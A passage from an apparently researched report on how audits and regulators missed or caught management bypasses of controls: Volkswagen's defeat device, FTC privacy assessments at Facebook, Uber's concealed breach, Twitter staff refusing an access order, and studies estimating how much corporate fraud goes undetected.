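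The researchers succeeded because they drove the cars in a way that the software did not recognize as a test, and had laboratory results for the same cars. Either set of measurements alone would have been much less informative. The researchers were no better than the regulators at measuring exhaust, and they did not need Volkswagen's cooperation, since anyone can get a Jetta.

Regulators could have added an on-road test to certification years earlier. They already knew about defeat devices. In 1974 Volkswagen itself paid $120,000 to settle an EPA complaint about devices that switched off emissions controls. In 1998 American regulators reached a settlement worth about $1 billion with makers of truck engines that passed the laboratory test but polluted far more on the highway. West Virginia University developed portable equipment for the on-road testing that followed, but for cars regulators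 continued to rely mainly on laboratory tests on rollers.

### Eighteen months of false explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the study's results in March 2014 and formed a task force to answer the regulators. In April its members gave the supervisor for product safety a presentation that included the possible fines per car if the regulators found the defeat device. Supervisors decided to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate. When CARB asked in October 2014 about the difference between road and laboratory emissions, Volkswagen's staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems.

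Volkswagen then offered a recall to fix the emissions with new software. In May 2015, CARB began testing recalled cars on rollers and on the road to check whether the fix had worked. Its staff also devised a test that repeated one part of the official cycle over and over. Emissions of nitrogen oxides rose during the test even though the system for removing them was warm enough to work, and none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results.

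CARB had not found the code, but it and the EPA could still refuse to certify the 2016 models until Volkswagen gave them an explanation that made sense. EY had similar power over Wirecard in June 2020, when it would not sign the accounts without proof of the cash.

On August 18, 2015, supervisors approved a script that would continue the concealment at the next day's meeting with CARB. An employee disobeyed it at the meeting and told the regulators that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted on September 3 that its 2-litre cars had a defeat device, and the EPA made the violation public on September 18.

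The regulators were less persistent about the 3-litre engine. In January 2015 CARB said it would not approve the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi's staff denied the problem in a presentation on March 24, and CARB approved the cars the next day. Even after the scandal broke, Volkswagen publicly denied that these engines had forbidden software. Audi conceded on November 19 that the engines had a defeat device, and it admitted to more in 2016.

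In late August 2015, a Volkswagen lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was imminent and that they should check what they had. Several understood this as advice to delete documents. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of them, many of which the company later recovered.

### What courts have found

In the United States, Volkswagen paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of settlements worth more than $15 billion over the cars and their pollution. American courts sentenced two employees who had pleaded guilty: James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months in prison, and Oliver Schmidt, who had run the office that dealt with American regulators, to seven years. In Germany, the company paid a €1 billion fine in 2018 for failures of supervision.

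In the most important German verdict, the Braunschweig court convicted four former managers of fraud on May 26, 2025, after a trial of almost four years. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Hadler received four and a half years in prison over more than two million cars. Hanno Jelden, a former senior engineer, received two years and seven months over nearly three million.

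The other two received suspended sentences, according to a news agency report on the German stock-market page *Volkswagen Vz Aktie*. One was the highest-ranking defendant, a former head of development who sat on the Volkswagen brand's board, one level below the group's board. The judges held each man responsible from the time he knew about the software, and they put the total damage at about €2.1 billion. The defendants had called themselves scapegoats. The verdict is not yet final because of an appeal.

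A fifth large trial opened in Braunschweig on November 24, 2026, against six former managers and employees. The charges include knowing about the defeat device and failing in their duty to stop the production and sale of the cars, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung. The alleged conduct is closer to tolerating a bypass than to ordering one. The court has scheduled more than 150 hearings, the last in December 2028. Brahmann (2026) writes in *VW-Dieselskandal* that the trials have not settled the question of responsibility.

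The highest-ranking person convicted so far is Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Audi. Fortune (2024) reports that he received a suspended sentence and a fine in June 2023 in exchange for a confession. He had settled with Volkswagen in 2021 over his liability to the company, but ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026) reports that an appeal court in Celle declared the settlement invalid in October 2026.

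### What Martin Winterkorn knew

Martin Winterkorn became Volkswagen's chief executive in January 2007, soon after the meeting at which the engineers were told not to get caught. Before that, he ran Audi, where the idea came from, but no court has found that he knew about it then. He resigned in September 2015, a few days after the EPA's announcement.

The documented warnings to him come from much later. Volkswagen disclosed in 2016 that staff put a memo about the West Virginia study in his weekend post in May 2014, and that nobody recorded whether he read it. He was also present in July 2015 when employees discussed the American problem around a regular meeting on product defects. An American indictment made public in 2018 alleges that he learned about the cheating on these occasions and agreed to continue concealing it. Volkswagen, by contrast, said that he asked for further clarification,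 and that it was unclear whether those present understood that the software broke American law.

Volkswagen's supervisory board concluded in 2021 that former chief executive Martin Winterkorn had failed to investigate the software fully and promptly from July 27, 2015. He agreed to pay the company about €11 million to settle the negligence claim, and did not admit to ordering or approving the defeat device.

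German prosecutors have gone further, charging him with fraud, market manipulation and giving false testimony to a parliamentary committee, according to TimesLIVE's *Dieselgate trial of former VW chief suspended due to ailing health* (2024). The market manipulation charge concerns the weeks before the scandal broke, when he allegedly knew about the software and deliberately kept it from investors. DW's *Market manipulation charges dropped against ex-VW CEO* (2021) reported that the court had dropped this charge and that his lawyers maintained he was innocent of everything. The court later revived the charge.

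The trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn began in September 2024, but his health soon interrupted it. In July 2025 the court provisionally terminated the proceedings because he was unfit to stand trial, though it can resume them if he recovers, according to The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025). It is completely open whether the case will ever finish, according to *Dieselprozess gegen Winterkorn vorerst gestoppt* (2025), and there was no sign by early December 2026 that it had resumed. A court may therefore never decide whether he tolerated the bypass, helped to hide it or heard about it too late.

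### Testing on the road

In the week after the scandal broke, the EPA told manufacturers it would add tests in other driving conditions but would not say which. Volkswagen's civil settlement required it to test its cars on American roads with portable analysers.

Europe made a bigger change. Its regulators already knew that diesels were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation reported that 15 modern diesels emitted on average about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides. Most experts blamed an old, undemanding laboratory test that manufacturers could pass without illegal software.

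Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have also had to pass a test on public roads, and since September 2019 all new cars have had to. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes with a portable analyser attached. Traffic, weather and the driver make every trip different, so the software has no fixed speed pattern to match. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Regulators later reduced this to 1.43 times, where the amount above the limit allows for measurement error.

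The best evidence on whether the road test worked comes from roadside sensors, which shine a beam through the exhaust of passing cars. The manufacturer has no part in the measurement, and the car cannot detect it. Studies in several European cities have found much lower nitrogen-oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from slightly older ones. Both groups had to meet the same laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, so a stricter limit cannot explain the improvement. Fear of prosecution may explain some of it, as every manufacturer had seen what happened to Volkswagen.

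The road test still has boundaries, such as a permitted range of temperatures and altitudes, and a manufacturer could design a car to keep emissions low only within them. Some manufacturers had already programmed their cars to reduce emissions control in cool weather, supposedly to protect the engine. The European Court of Justice ruled in December 2020 that preventing an engine from clogging or ageing does not justify a defeat device.

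Europe still sets official fuel consumption figures in the laboratory, which makes them a useful comparison. In 2024 the European Commission published data from fuel meters inside cars registered in 2021. On the road, petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20 per cent more carbon dioxide than their official figures, and plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures.

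## Have privacy and security assessments of technology companies done better?

At Facebook, Uber and Twitter, the relevant controls governed access to personal data and internal computer systems, which makes these companies a closer match for an AI developer than Wirecard or Volkswagen. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, oversaw all three. Facebook's outside assessor passed its controls while the company knew about a large misuse of its users' data. Uber hid a data breach from the FTC. At Twitter, employees refused to carry out the new owner's order in full, and the control stayed in place.

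### What an FTC order makes a company do

When the FTC accuses a company of deceiving its users about privacy, the company usually settles by accepting an order, which typically lasts 20 years. Google accepted one in 2011. Facebook's took effect in 2012, after the FTC accused it of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. Both companies had to set up a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to report on it every two years. A company that breaks its order can face large fines, which the FTC generally cannot impose for a first offence.

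The assessor describes the company's privacy controls and explains why they suit a business of its size and type. It then certifies that the controls worked well enough throughout the period to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. Financial auditors also give "reasonable assurance", but they compare the accounts with published accounting rules, whereas Facebook's managers wrote the criteria for their own assessment.

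In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018) explains that Google and Facebook chose a type of review called an attestation, which starts from management's assertions about its own controls. She quotes a security expert who compares a similar certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Another expert says that an assessor would check whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor would try to set up an account with a weak one.

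Google's assessor checked seven points, among them that the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. The FTC had promised more than this. In 2012 its head of consumer protection said auditors would make sure that Google and Facebook kept the commitments in their privacy policies. Hoofnagle, in *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, likewise complains that policymakers mistake these assessments for formal audits. (Some of the security certifications that AI developers hold are attestations too.)

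### Facebook's clean report

In 2014 a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, began using a personality quiz to collect data from Facebook. The quiz gathered information about the people who installed it and about their friends, who had not. Kogan broke Facebook's rules for app developers by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

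*The Guardian* reported on the transfer in December 2015. Facebook asked Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and accepted their written assurances that they had. The SEC alleged in 2019 that Facebook had discovered the misuse in 2015 but for more than two years told investors only that such misuse could happen. Facebook paid $100 million to settle, without admitting or denying the allegation.

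Facebook had chosen PwC, another of the big accounting firms, as its assessor. PwC's report of April 12, 2017 covered the two years to February 11, 2017, which included both the newspaper story and Facebook's response. PwC nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". The public learned of this only after the scandal broke in March 2018, when EPIC (2018), a privacy campaign group, obtained a redacted copy of the report through a freedom of information request.

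Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter about the previous assessment that its programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls, and that PwC had tested the controls. They included background checks and training for new employees, an annual review of privacy risks, and reviews of products by staff from several departments. But PwC tested only whether Facebook operated the controls that Facebook had listed, and a company can train all its employees and hold its annual risk review on time while an app developer sells its users' data.

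The most important control was Facebook's enforcement of its rules for app developers. In a 2019 complaint, the FTC alleged that Facebook considered how much money a developer brought in when deciding how severely to punish it, which gave lucrative developers something like an exemption. Facebook's leaders seem to have tolerated weak enforcement and then kept quiet about the result, but there is no evidence that they ordered anyone to help Cambridge Analytica. PwC's report is redacted, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much PwC knew.

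The FTC's questions about the assessments concerned companies that Facebook had bought. In June 2015 it asked PwC to verify in detail how far its work had covered these acquisitions. PwC sent its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC. PwC also offered to speak to the FTC directly, but the regulator was still relying on an assessor that saw itself as answering to the company it assessed. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

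### What the 2019 order changed

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order and accepted a much stricter one. The assessor must now gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely mainly on what management asserts. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove an assessor it doesn't trust. A committee of independent directors oversees privacy and receives the assessor's reports.

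Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify to the FTC every quarter that the company is complying with its privacy programme, and every year that it is complying with the whole order. A false certification can bring civil or criminal penalties. Like a management representation letter, the certification will not stop a dishonest chief executive, but it will make it harder for an honest, inattentive one to claim that privacy was someone else's responsibility. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, objecting among other things that it treated Facebook's executives too leniently.

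The first assessment under the new order suggests that the rules on evidence made a difference. The consulting firm Protiviti examined six months of the new programme. MLex, a news service on regulation, reported that Protiviti did not rely on management's assertions and found gaps and weaknesses, though it thought the foundations were in place. Facebook accepted Protiviti's three main observations and promised to make its privacy department an independent compliance function. Protti (2021) gave the company's more favourable view in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, saying that the agreement had improved virtually every aspect of its approach to privacy.

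Protiviti could be critical more easily than PwC could in 2017, because it was assessing the programme shortly after a scandal, when the programme was new and everyone expected it to be unfinished. But the FTC was able to use Protiviti's findings, and cited them in May 2023 when it proposed tighter restrictions on the company, by then called Meta. Meta dismissed the proposal as a political stunt and went to court.

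### Uber's $100,000 bug bounty

Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, deceived the FTC rather than an auditor. The case is relevant because the FTC's investigation was in some ways a tougher check than an assessment. The FTC could demand documents and sworn testimony, and in May 2015 it had formally asked Uber for details of any data breach.

That investigation followed a breach in 2014. An outsider found a key to Uber's data storage in publicly posted code and used it to download drivers' details. Sullivan joined Uber in 2015 and helped answer the FTC's questions. On November 4, 2016, he testified under oath about how Uber stored its keys and encrypted its data.

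Ten days later Sullivan received an email from one of the hackers who had copied Uber's database. They had again found a key in Uber's code, this time in a private account. They took about 600,000 driver's licence numbers, along with other data on about 57 million users and drivers. Sullivan's staff saw the problem at once, and one noted in their shared incident log that he had just testified "on this specific topic".

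Uber had a bug bounty programme, which pays friendly hackers to report security flaws. Its usual maximum was $10,000, and its rules specifically excluded people who downloaded users' data. Craig Clark, a lawyer on Sullivan's team, testified that Sullivan asked him how they could fit the breach into the programme, according to a January 2023 order by the trial judge, which Sullivan's lawyers reprinted in the appendix to his 2026 petition to the Supreme Court. The cover-up then went as follows:

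1. Sullivan's team drafted a non-disclosure agreement in which the hackers promised that they had not taken or stored any data. Clark pointed out that this was false, and Sullivan told him the wording would stay.
2. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 on December 8, 2016, although they had signed only with pseudonyms. In January it identified them and got them to sign again with their real names.
3. Sullivan did not tell the Uber lawyers who were dealing with the FTC. In April 2017 they showed him a draft letter asking the FTC to close its investigation, partly because Uber had improved its security. He replied that it looked fine.

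Clark had a motive to blame his boss, since prosecutors had given him immunity. But the trial exhibits also showed edits to the agreement attributed to Sullivan. The false wording served the same purpose as a forged invoice, because anyone who later found the $100,000 payment would also have found a contract explaining it.

The breach came to light after Uber appointed a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in August 2017. Sullivan's staff prepared an accurate summary for him, but Sullivan removed the admission that the hackers had taken data and claimed that Uber had paid them only after identifying them. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach that November. The FTC, which had been about to settle with Uber, withdrew from the deal and added stricter terms.

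### What the chief executive knew

An FBI agent's affidavit, filed with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Summons in a Criminal Case* (2020), alleges that Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time of the breach, was the only senior executive besides Sullivan who knew the details. Sullivan texted him at about 1:28 a.m. on November 15, and they spoke for about five minutes. At 1:38 Kalanick replied that he wanted to be sure what the hacker had and whether Uber could treat this as a bug bounty, adding that "resources can be flexible in order to put this to bed" (MPR News, *Former Uber executive charged with paying 'hush money' to conceal massive breach*, 2020).

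The message shows that he knew of the plan and was willing to pay, but not that he knew Sullivan would put a false statement in the contract or keep the breach from the FTC. Prosecutors never charged him, and the judge who sentenced Sullivan wondered aloud why not (Atkins, 2023, *Ex-Uber Exec Gets Probation For Obstructing 2016 Hack*). Sullivan's side argued that he had not acted alone, and that the legal department was responsible for deciding whom to tell. The second argument is weaker because Sullivan did not tell the lawyers handling the FTC investigation about the breach.

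A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing the hackers' crime. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). In May 2023 the judge gave him three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service.

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the non-disclosure agreement had made the hackers' access lawful after the fact. The appeal judges rejected this (McKeown, 2025, *USA v. Sullivan*). He also argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The judges did not decide that question, because Uber admittedly had such a duty and they were sure the jury had found that he caused Uber to break it. The case ended on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it (Supreme Court, 2026, *Order List*).

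### "Full access to everything"

Twitter had been under an FTC order since 2011. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million for targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for security. It also accepted a new order that required a stronger privacy and security programme with outside assessments. Elon Musk bought the company that October.

In December 2022 Musk wanted a group of outside writers to examine how Twitter's previous managers had moderated content. He told employees to give them "full access to everything", the Sun Journal reported, citing a February 2024 letter from the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, to House Republicans. Experienced security employees worried that this would expose users' private information and break the order. They had other employees look things up for the writers rather than give the writers direct access to Twitter's systems.

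Khan wrote that the staff were right to be concerned, because Musk had told them to do things that would have violated the order. Bloomberg News' *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024) reported that the FTC's investigation was still open at the time.

This account comes from the FTC, which was defending itself against House Republicans' accusation that it had harassed Musk for political reasons. The House Judiciary Committee claimed that the FTC had rushed its vote on the 2022 order because Musk was about to buy Twitter. Khan replied that Twitter's own lawyers had asked for a quick vote so that the sale could go smoothly. Check My Ads, an advocacy group that wants to keep the order, points out that the commissioners approved it unanimously.

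The company, which Musk renamed X, had a more serious complaint about its assessor. EY, the firm that had audited Wirecard, took on the first assessment under the new order but withdrew in early 2023. In July X asked a federal court to release it from the order. Citing an EY partner's testimony, it argued that FTC staff had pressed EY to reach a negative conclusion before EY had done the work. The government denied that the FTC had dictated any result. The judge denied X's request on November 16, 2023. The order stayed in force, but the ruling did not settle exactly what the FTC had said to EY.

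X's complaint is the opposite of the one about PwC and Facebook. If X was right, its assessor wanted to please the regulator, which made it no more independent than an assessor that wants to please its client. But X was bound to get some pointed questions, because its chief executive had just tried to give outsiders unrestricted access to its systems.

### Why one control held

Musk could not set up the writers' access himself. He had to rely on employees, who could refuse, and staff objected before anything improper had happened. At Facebook and Uber, outsiders already had the data, so the leaders only needed subordinates to keep quiet. It is much easier to get subordinates to do that than to get them to do something unlawful.

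The Twitter staff could also cite an FTC order, which bound the company whoever owned it and which Musk had no power to waive. Their refusal therefore rested on more than their own disagreement with him. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, took their objections to a head of department, who overruled them. The Twitter staff offered Musk a way to get most of what he wanted, which probably made their refusal easier to accept.

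But legal pressure was not enough by itself. Uber's security team knew about the FTC investigation and helped Sullivan anyway. Uber was not yet under an order, and Sullivan had excluded the lawyers whose job was to answer the FTC. At Twitter, by contrast, the people who controlled access also understood what the order required.

That was partly luck. Twitter's heads of security, privacy and compliance had all resigned in November 2022, a few weeks before the writers arrived, and Musk had dismissed about half the workforce. He could have kept dismissing people until he found someone willing to create the accounts. One of his lawyers had assured employees that the company, not they, would be liable for breaking the order. They had some reason to doubt this because a jury had convicted Sullivan five weeks earlier, though for hiding a breach and not for following instructions.

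## How often do audits catch fraud by top managers?

FTX, Wirecard and Enron became famous partly because their auditors missed so much, so they are a poor guide to how often auditors fail. Larger samples help, but they include only frauds that somebody found. Most researchers have studied these, and only a few have tried to estimate how many went undetected.

### Chief executives in the SEC's files

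COSO, a group of five American accounting and finance associations, commissioned one of the most detailed counts, *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010). The study used 1,759 SEC enforcement releases from 1998 to 2007 to identify 347 companies that the SEC had accused of fraudulent reporting. In 89 per cent of these cases, the SEC named the chief executive, the finance chief or both, the executives who sign the management representation letter. It named the chief executive in 72 per cent of cases and the finance chief in 65 per cent.

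The median fraud involved $12 million and lasted two years, long enough to span at least one annual audit. Nearly all of the companies received a clean audit opinion on the last false accounts they published.

The sample almost guarantees that result, so it doesn't show that auditors miss nearly every fraud. An auditor who finds fraud in draft accounts can insist on corrections, and then the company never publishes the false version. Such a company is unlikely to appear in the SEC's files, so Beasley and colleagues could not work out what share of frauds auditors miss.

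The largest accounting firms audited 79 per cent of the fraudulent companies and 83 per cent of similar companies with no known fraud, so hiring one of them was little evidence that a company's accounts were honest. The two groups also had similar audit committees. Fraudulent companies were more likely to have changed auditors (26 per cent against 12 per cent) and slightly more likely to have disclosed dealings with related parties.

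Auditors also gave separate opinions on the controls at a few of the fraudulent companies. They judged the controls effective unless the company had already announced a correction to its accounts. The sample is too small to prove much, but warnings this late are of little use.

The study's main weakness is that the SEC chose the cases. The SEC has limited staff and may prefer cases it expects to win or those with a prominent defendant, which could inflate the 89 per cent figure. Most of the accused neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Only 61 of the companies issued false accounts after 2002, so the study cannot show whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act helped.

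### Who exposes a fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined who first brought to light 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with assets above $750 million. They drew the cases from shareholder class actions, excluding those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They read about 800 news articles per case and credited whoever first set the exposure in motion. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins.

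In 64 cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the other 152, short sellers 14.5 per cent, and journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each. Auditors exposed 10.5 per cent, or about 16 cases, and the SEC 7 per cent. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the auditors' share fell to 7 per cent and the journalists' rose to 24 per cent.

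Auditors see the company's books every year, so exposing a tenth of frauds is a weak record. Their incentives may partly explain it. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 per cent of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. Dyck and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the auditors who exposed fraud won more business elsewhere.

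Employees fared even worse. Of those who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. But employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, and American law gives people who report fraud against the government 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers.

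The auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent after the Enron-era reforms. The researchers link this to a stricter auditing standard on fraud, approved in October 2002. Another possible reason is that Arthur Andersen's collapse had just forced hundreds of large companies to change auditors.

Like the COSO study, this one leaves out cases where an auditor quietly made a client correct its draft accounts, as well as frauds that nobody ever found. Almost all the lawsuits settled, so some of the 216 cases may have been negligence rather than fraud.

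### Why Andersen's clients are a natural experiment

One way to estimate hidden fraud is to pick companies without regard to whether they are cheating, examine them much more closely than usual, and see how much more fraud turns up. Ordinary changes of auditor can't be used for this, since companies choose when to change, sometimes because the old auditor has started asking awkward questions.

Andersen's collapse took away that choice. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American listed companies, and all of them needed a new auditor, whether or not their own accounts were sound. They had not expected this, so a dishonest finance chief had no reason to prepare for it. The new auditors did not want to take on another Enron, and journalists and short sellers were looking for one.

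Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Assume that the same share of companies in both groups was cheating before Andersen collapsed.
2. Assume that the extra scrutiny exposed every cheat among Andersen's former clients. The share exposed in that group is then the true share of cheats.
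3. Among the other companies, the share exposed equals the true share of cheats multiplied by the normal chance of discovery.
4. Divide the share exposed among the other companies by the share exposed among Andersen's former clients. The true share of cheats cancels out, which leaves the normal chance of discovery.

They did this for four kinds of misconduct. The numbers of companies in the table follow from their published totals and ratios.

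| What came to light | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Normal chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed directly or indirectly by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud of any kind, from class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

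The second assumption is most plausible for the top two rows, because a new auditor can find false accounts more easily than a secret price-fixing deal. Pooling those rows gives a normal chance of discovery of 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), so about two frauds in three stay hidden.

The researchers used this to estimate how common fraud is. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of fraud that comes to light, gives a total of about 10 per cent of large companies, with a range of 7 to 14 per cent. The same method suggests that 41 per cent were misreporting in some way more serious than a clerical error, though the researchers warn that much of this may have been inconsequential.

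### How far to trust the one-third

The second assumption is surely false, since no amount of scrutiny finds everything. About a quarter of Andersen's former clients followed their audit partner to a new firm. Other companies probably also faced tougher questions after Enron. Both facts make the estimated chance of discovery in normal times too high, so Dyck and colleagues treat one-third as an upper limit.

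But the method could also overestimate hidden fraud. A nervous new auditor may insist on correcting a debatable judgement that another auditor would have accepted, and lawyers may have been quicker to sue a company that Andersen had audited. The method would count these extra corrections and lawsuits as hidden fraud.

The result would also be wrong if Andersen's clients had cheated more. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. Four of the measures cover only discovered misconduct, so they could miss a difference that Andersen had helped to hide. The other four are more reassuring because they use scores that predict manipulation from patterns in a company's accounts.

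A further test covered 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded. The two groups had similar rates of corrections and SEC enforcement. The gap in class actions was larger, but it could easily have been chance. Andersen's former clients did not have clearly fewer cases in this period, as they should have if the scrutiny had merely brought forward discoveries that were coming anyway.

The estimate for auditor-exposed fraud is fragile because it comes from only 21 cases. Excluding communications and transport companies raises it from 0.29 to 0.59 but barely changes the estimate for corrected accounts. The headline figures have also changed since a draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), which put the chance of discovery at one in four and the share of fraudulent companies at one in seven. Most estimates by other methods lie between 10 and 18 per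 cent of companies, although in one model 73 per cent of chief executives manipulate their accounts.

The one-third figure covers frauds discovered by anyone, including journalists and employees. If a third of frauds come to light and auditors expose about a tenth of those, auditors publicly expose roughly 3 frauds in every 100. This estimate is crude because it combines two different samples and leaves out whatever auditors stop before publication.

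### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest report, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each member described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

Tips exposed 43 per cent of these frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit found 15 per cent and external audit only about 2 per cent, although 83 per cent of the organisations had their accounts audited by an outside firm.

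The 2 per cent figure is a little unfair to auditors. Nine cases in ten involved theft or misuse of the organisation's assets, such as false invoices, and the median loss was $104,000, far below what most auditors of a large company would consider material. Only 6 per cent involved false financial statements, which external audits are mainly meant to detect.

Rank made a large difference:

| Offender | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to discovery |
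|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

Organisations also punished executives less severely. They dismissed 52 per cent of executives, compared with 75 per cent of ordinary employees, and 12 per cent of executives received no internal punishment.

The examiners named override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19 per cent of cases, behind a lack of controls at 33 per cent. Override accounted for about a fifth of cases at every rank, including the lowest, so ACFE evidently uses the term more broadly than auditors use "management override".

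The frauds in this survey are not a random sample, because members chose their own largest case and the survey accepted only completed investigations in which they were reasonably sure who committed the fraud. About 22 per cent of respondents were internal auditors and 2 per cent were external auditors, which may overstate internal audit's share of detections. Tips probably do uncover more frauds than audits, since they have ranked first in every edition since 1996, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

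### What a clean opinion tells a reader

None of these studies measures *d*, the share of misreporting companies that an audit catches before the auditor signs. The following example uses invented inputs to show why *d* matters to investors.

Suppose that 10 per cent of companies misreport and that auditors wrongly refuse a clean opinion to 2 per cent of honest ones. The chance that a company with a clean opinion is misreporting is then

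0.1(1 − *d*) / (0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9 × 0.98).

For 1,000 companies, of which 100 misreport, this works out as follows:

| | Audit catches 30% (*d* = 0.3) | Audit catches 90% (*d* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting companies with a clean opinion | 70 | 10 |
| Honest companies with a clean opinion | 882 | 882 |
| Chance that a company with a clean opinion misreports | 7.4% | 1.1% |
| Chance that a company refused one misreports | 62.5% | 83% |

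With the weaker audit, a clean opinion lowers the chance of misreporting only from 10 to 7.4 per cent. A refusal to give one raises it to 62.5 per cent, so a refusal can be a strong warning even from a weak audit, though it is rare.

A clean opinion is also weak evidence against a specific accusation. Suppose an investor has read a newspaper's evidence against a company and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the company is a fraud. A clean opinion from the weaker audit should lower that estimate only to 42 per cent. Wirecard cited its audits when it defended its revenues in 2020, but they should have given people little reassurance.

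Several clean opinions in a row may be little more reassuring than one, because the same firm tends to repeat the same procedures, and a trick that works against them once will probably work again. If each year's audit had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching the fraud, five clean opinions would cut the chance of misreporting from 10 to about 2 per cent. In the worst case, a trick that gets past the first audit also gets past the rest, and the later opinions add no evidence.

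### Frauds that never happen

All these counts leave out deterrence, which auditors can fairly call one of their main services. A finance chief who expects the auditor to confirm a deposit with the bank may never invent one, and nobody can count the frauds that people decided not to commit. Beasley and colleagues concede that they cannot measure deterrence. The Andersen experiment excludes it by design, since it covers only misconduct that had already begun.

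Deterrence could matter more than detection. In the example above, suppose that 20 per cent of companies would misreport if nobody audited them, and that the prospect of an audit deters half of those. Deterrence then cuts the rate from 20 to 10 per cent, while detection by the weaker audit lowers it only from 10 to 7.4 per cent.

There is little evidence that audits deter fraud. In ACFE's survey, the median loss was $100,000 at organisations with an external audit and $150,000 at those without. The difference was larger for surprise audits, with a median loss of $74,000 against $149,000 and discovery after 8 months instead of 16. But organisations that pay for surprise audits probably have other good controls too. Every organisation in the survey had suffered a fraud, so the figures cannot show how many organisations avoided one.

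Iliev's study provides somewhat better evidence. It compared companies on either side of a size threshold and found that the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on controls led companies to report profits more cautiously, but it did not measure how many frauds the rules prevented. Outside accounting, European diesel cars became much cleaner once manufacturers knew the cars would be tested on the road.

An audit rule may be worth its cost even if it deters only a little fraud. Dyck and colleagues put the cost of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act at $19.9 billion a year in 2004. They estimate that cutting the share of fraudulent companies from 10 to 9 per cent would have saved shareholders about $25 billion a year, but they do not claim that the Act achieved this.

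Deterrence also depends on what executives expect of an auditor. An executive who has seen the auditor accept a letter from a trustee instead of one from the bank has little reason to fear next year's audit.

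## Was it poor auditing, or could no ordinary audit have caught these bypasses?

The outside checks at FTX, Wirecard, Enron and Volkswagen failed for different reasons, and poor auditing was only one of them.

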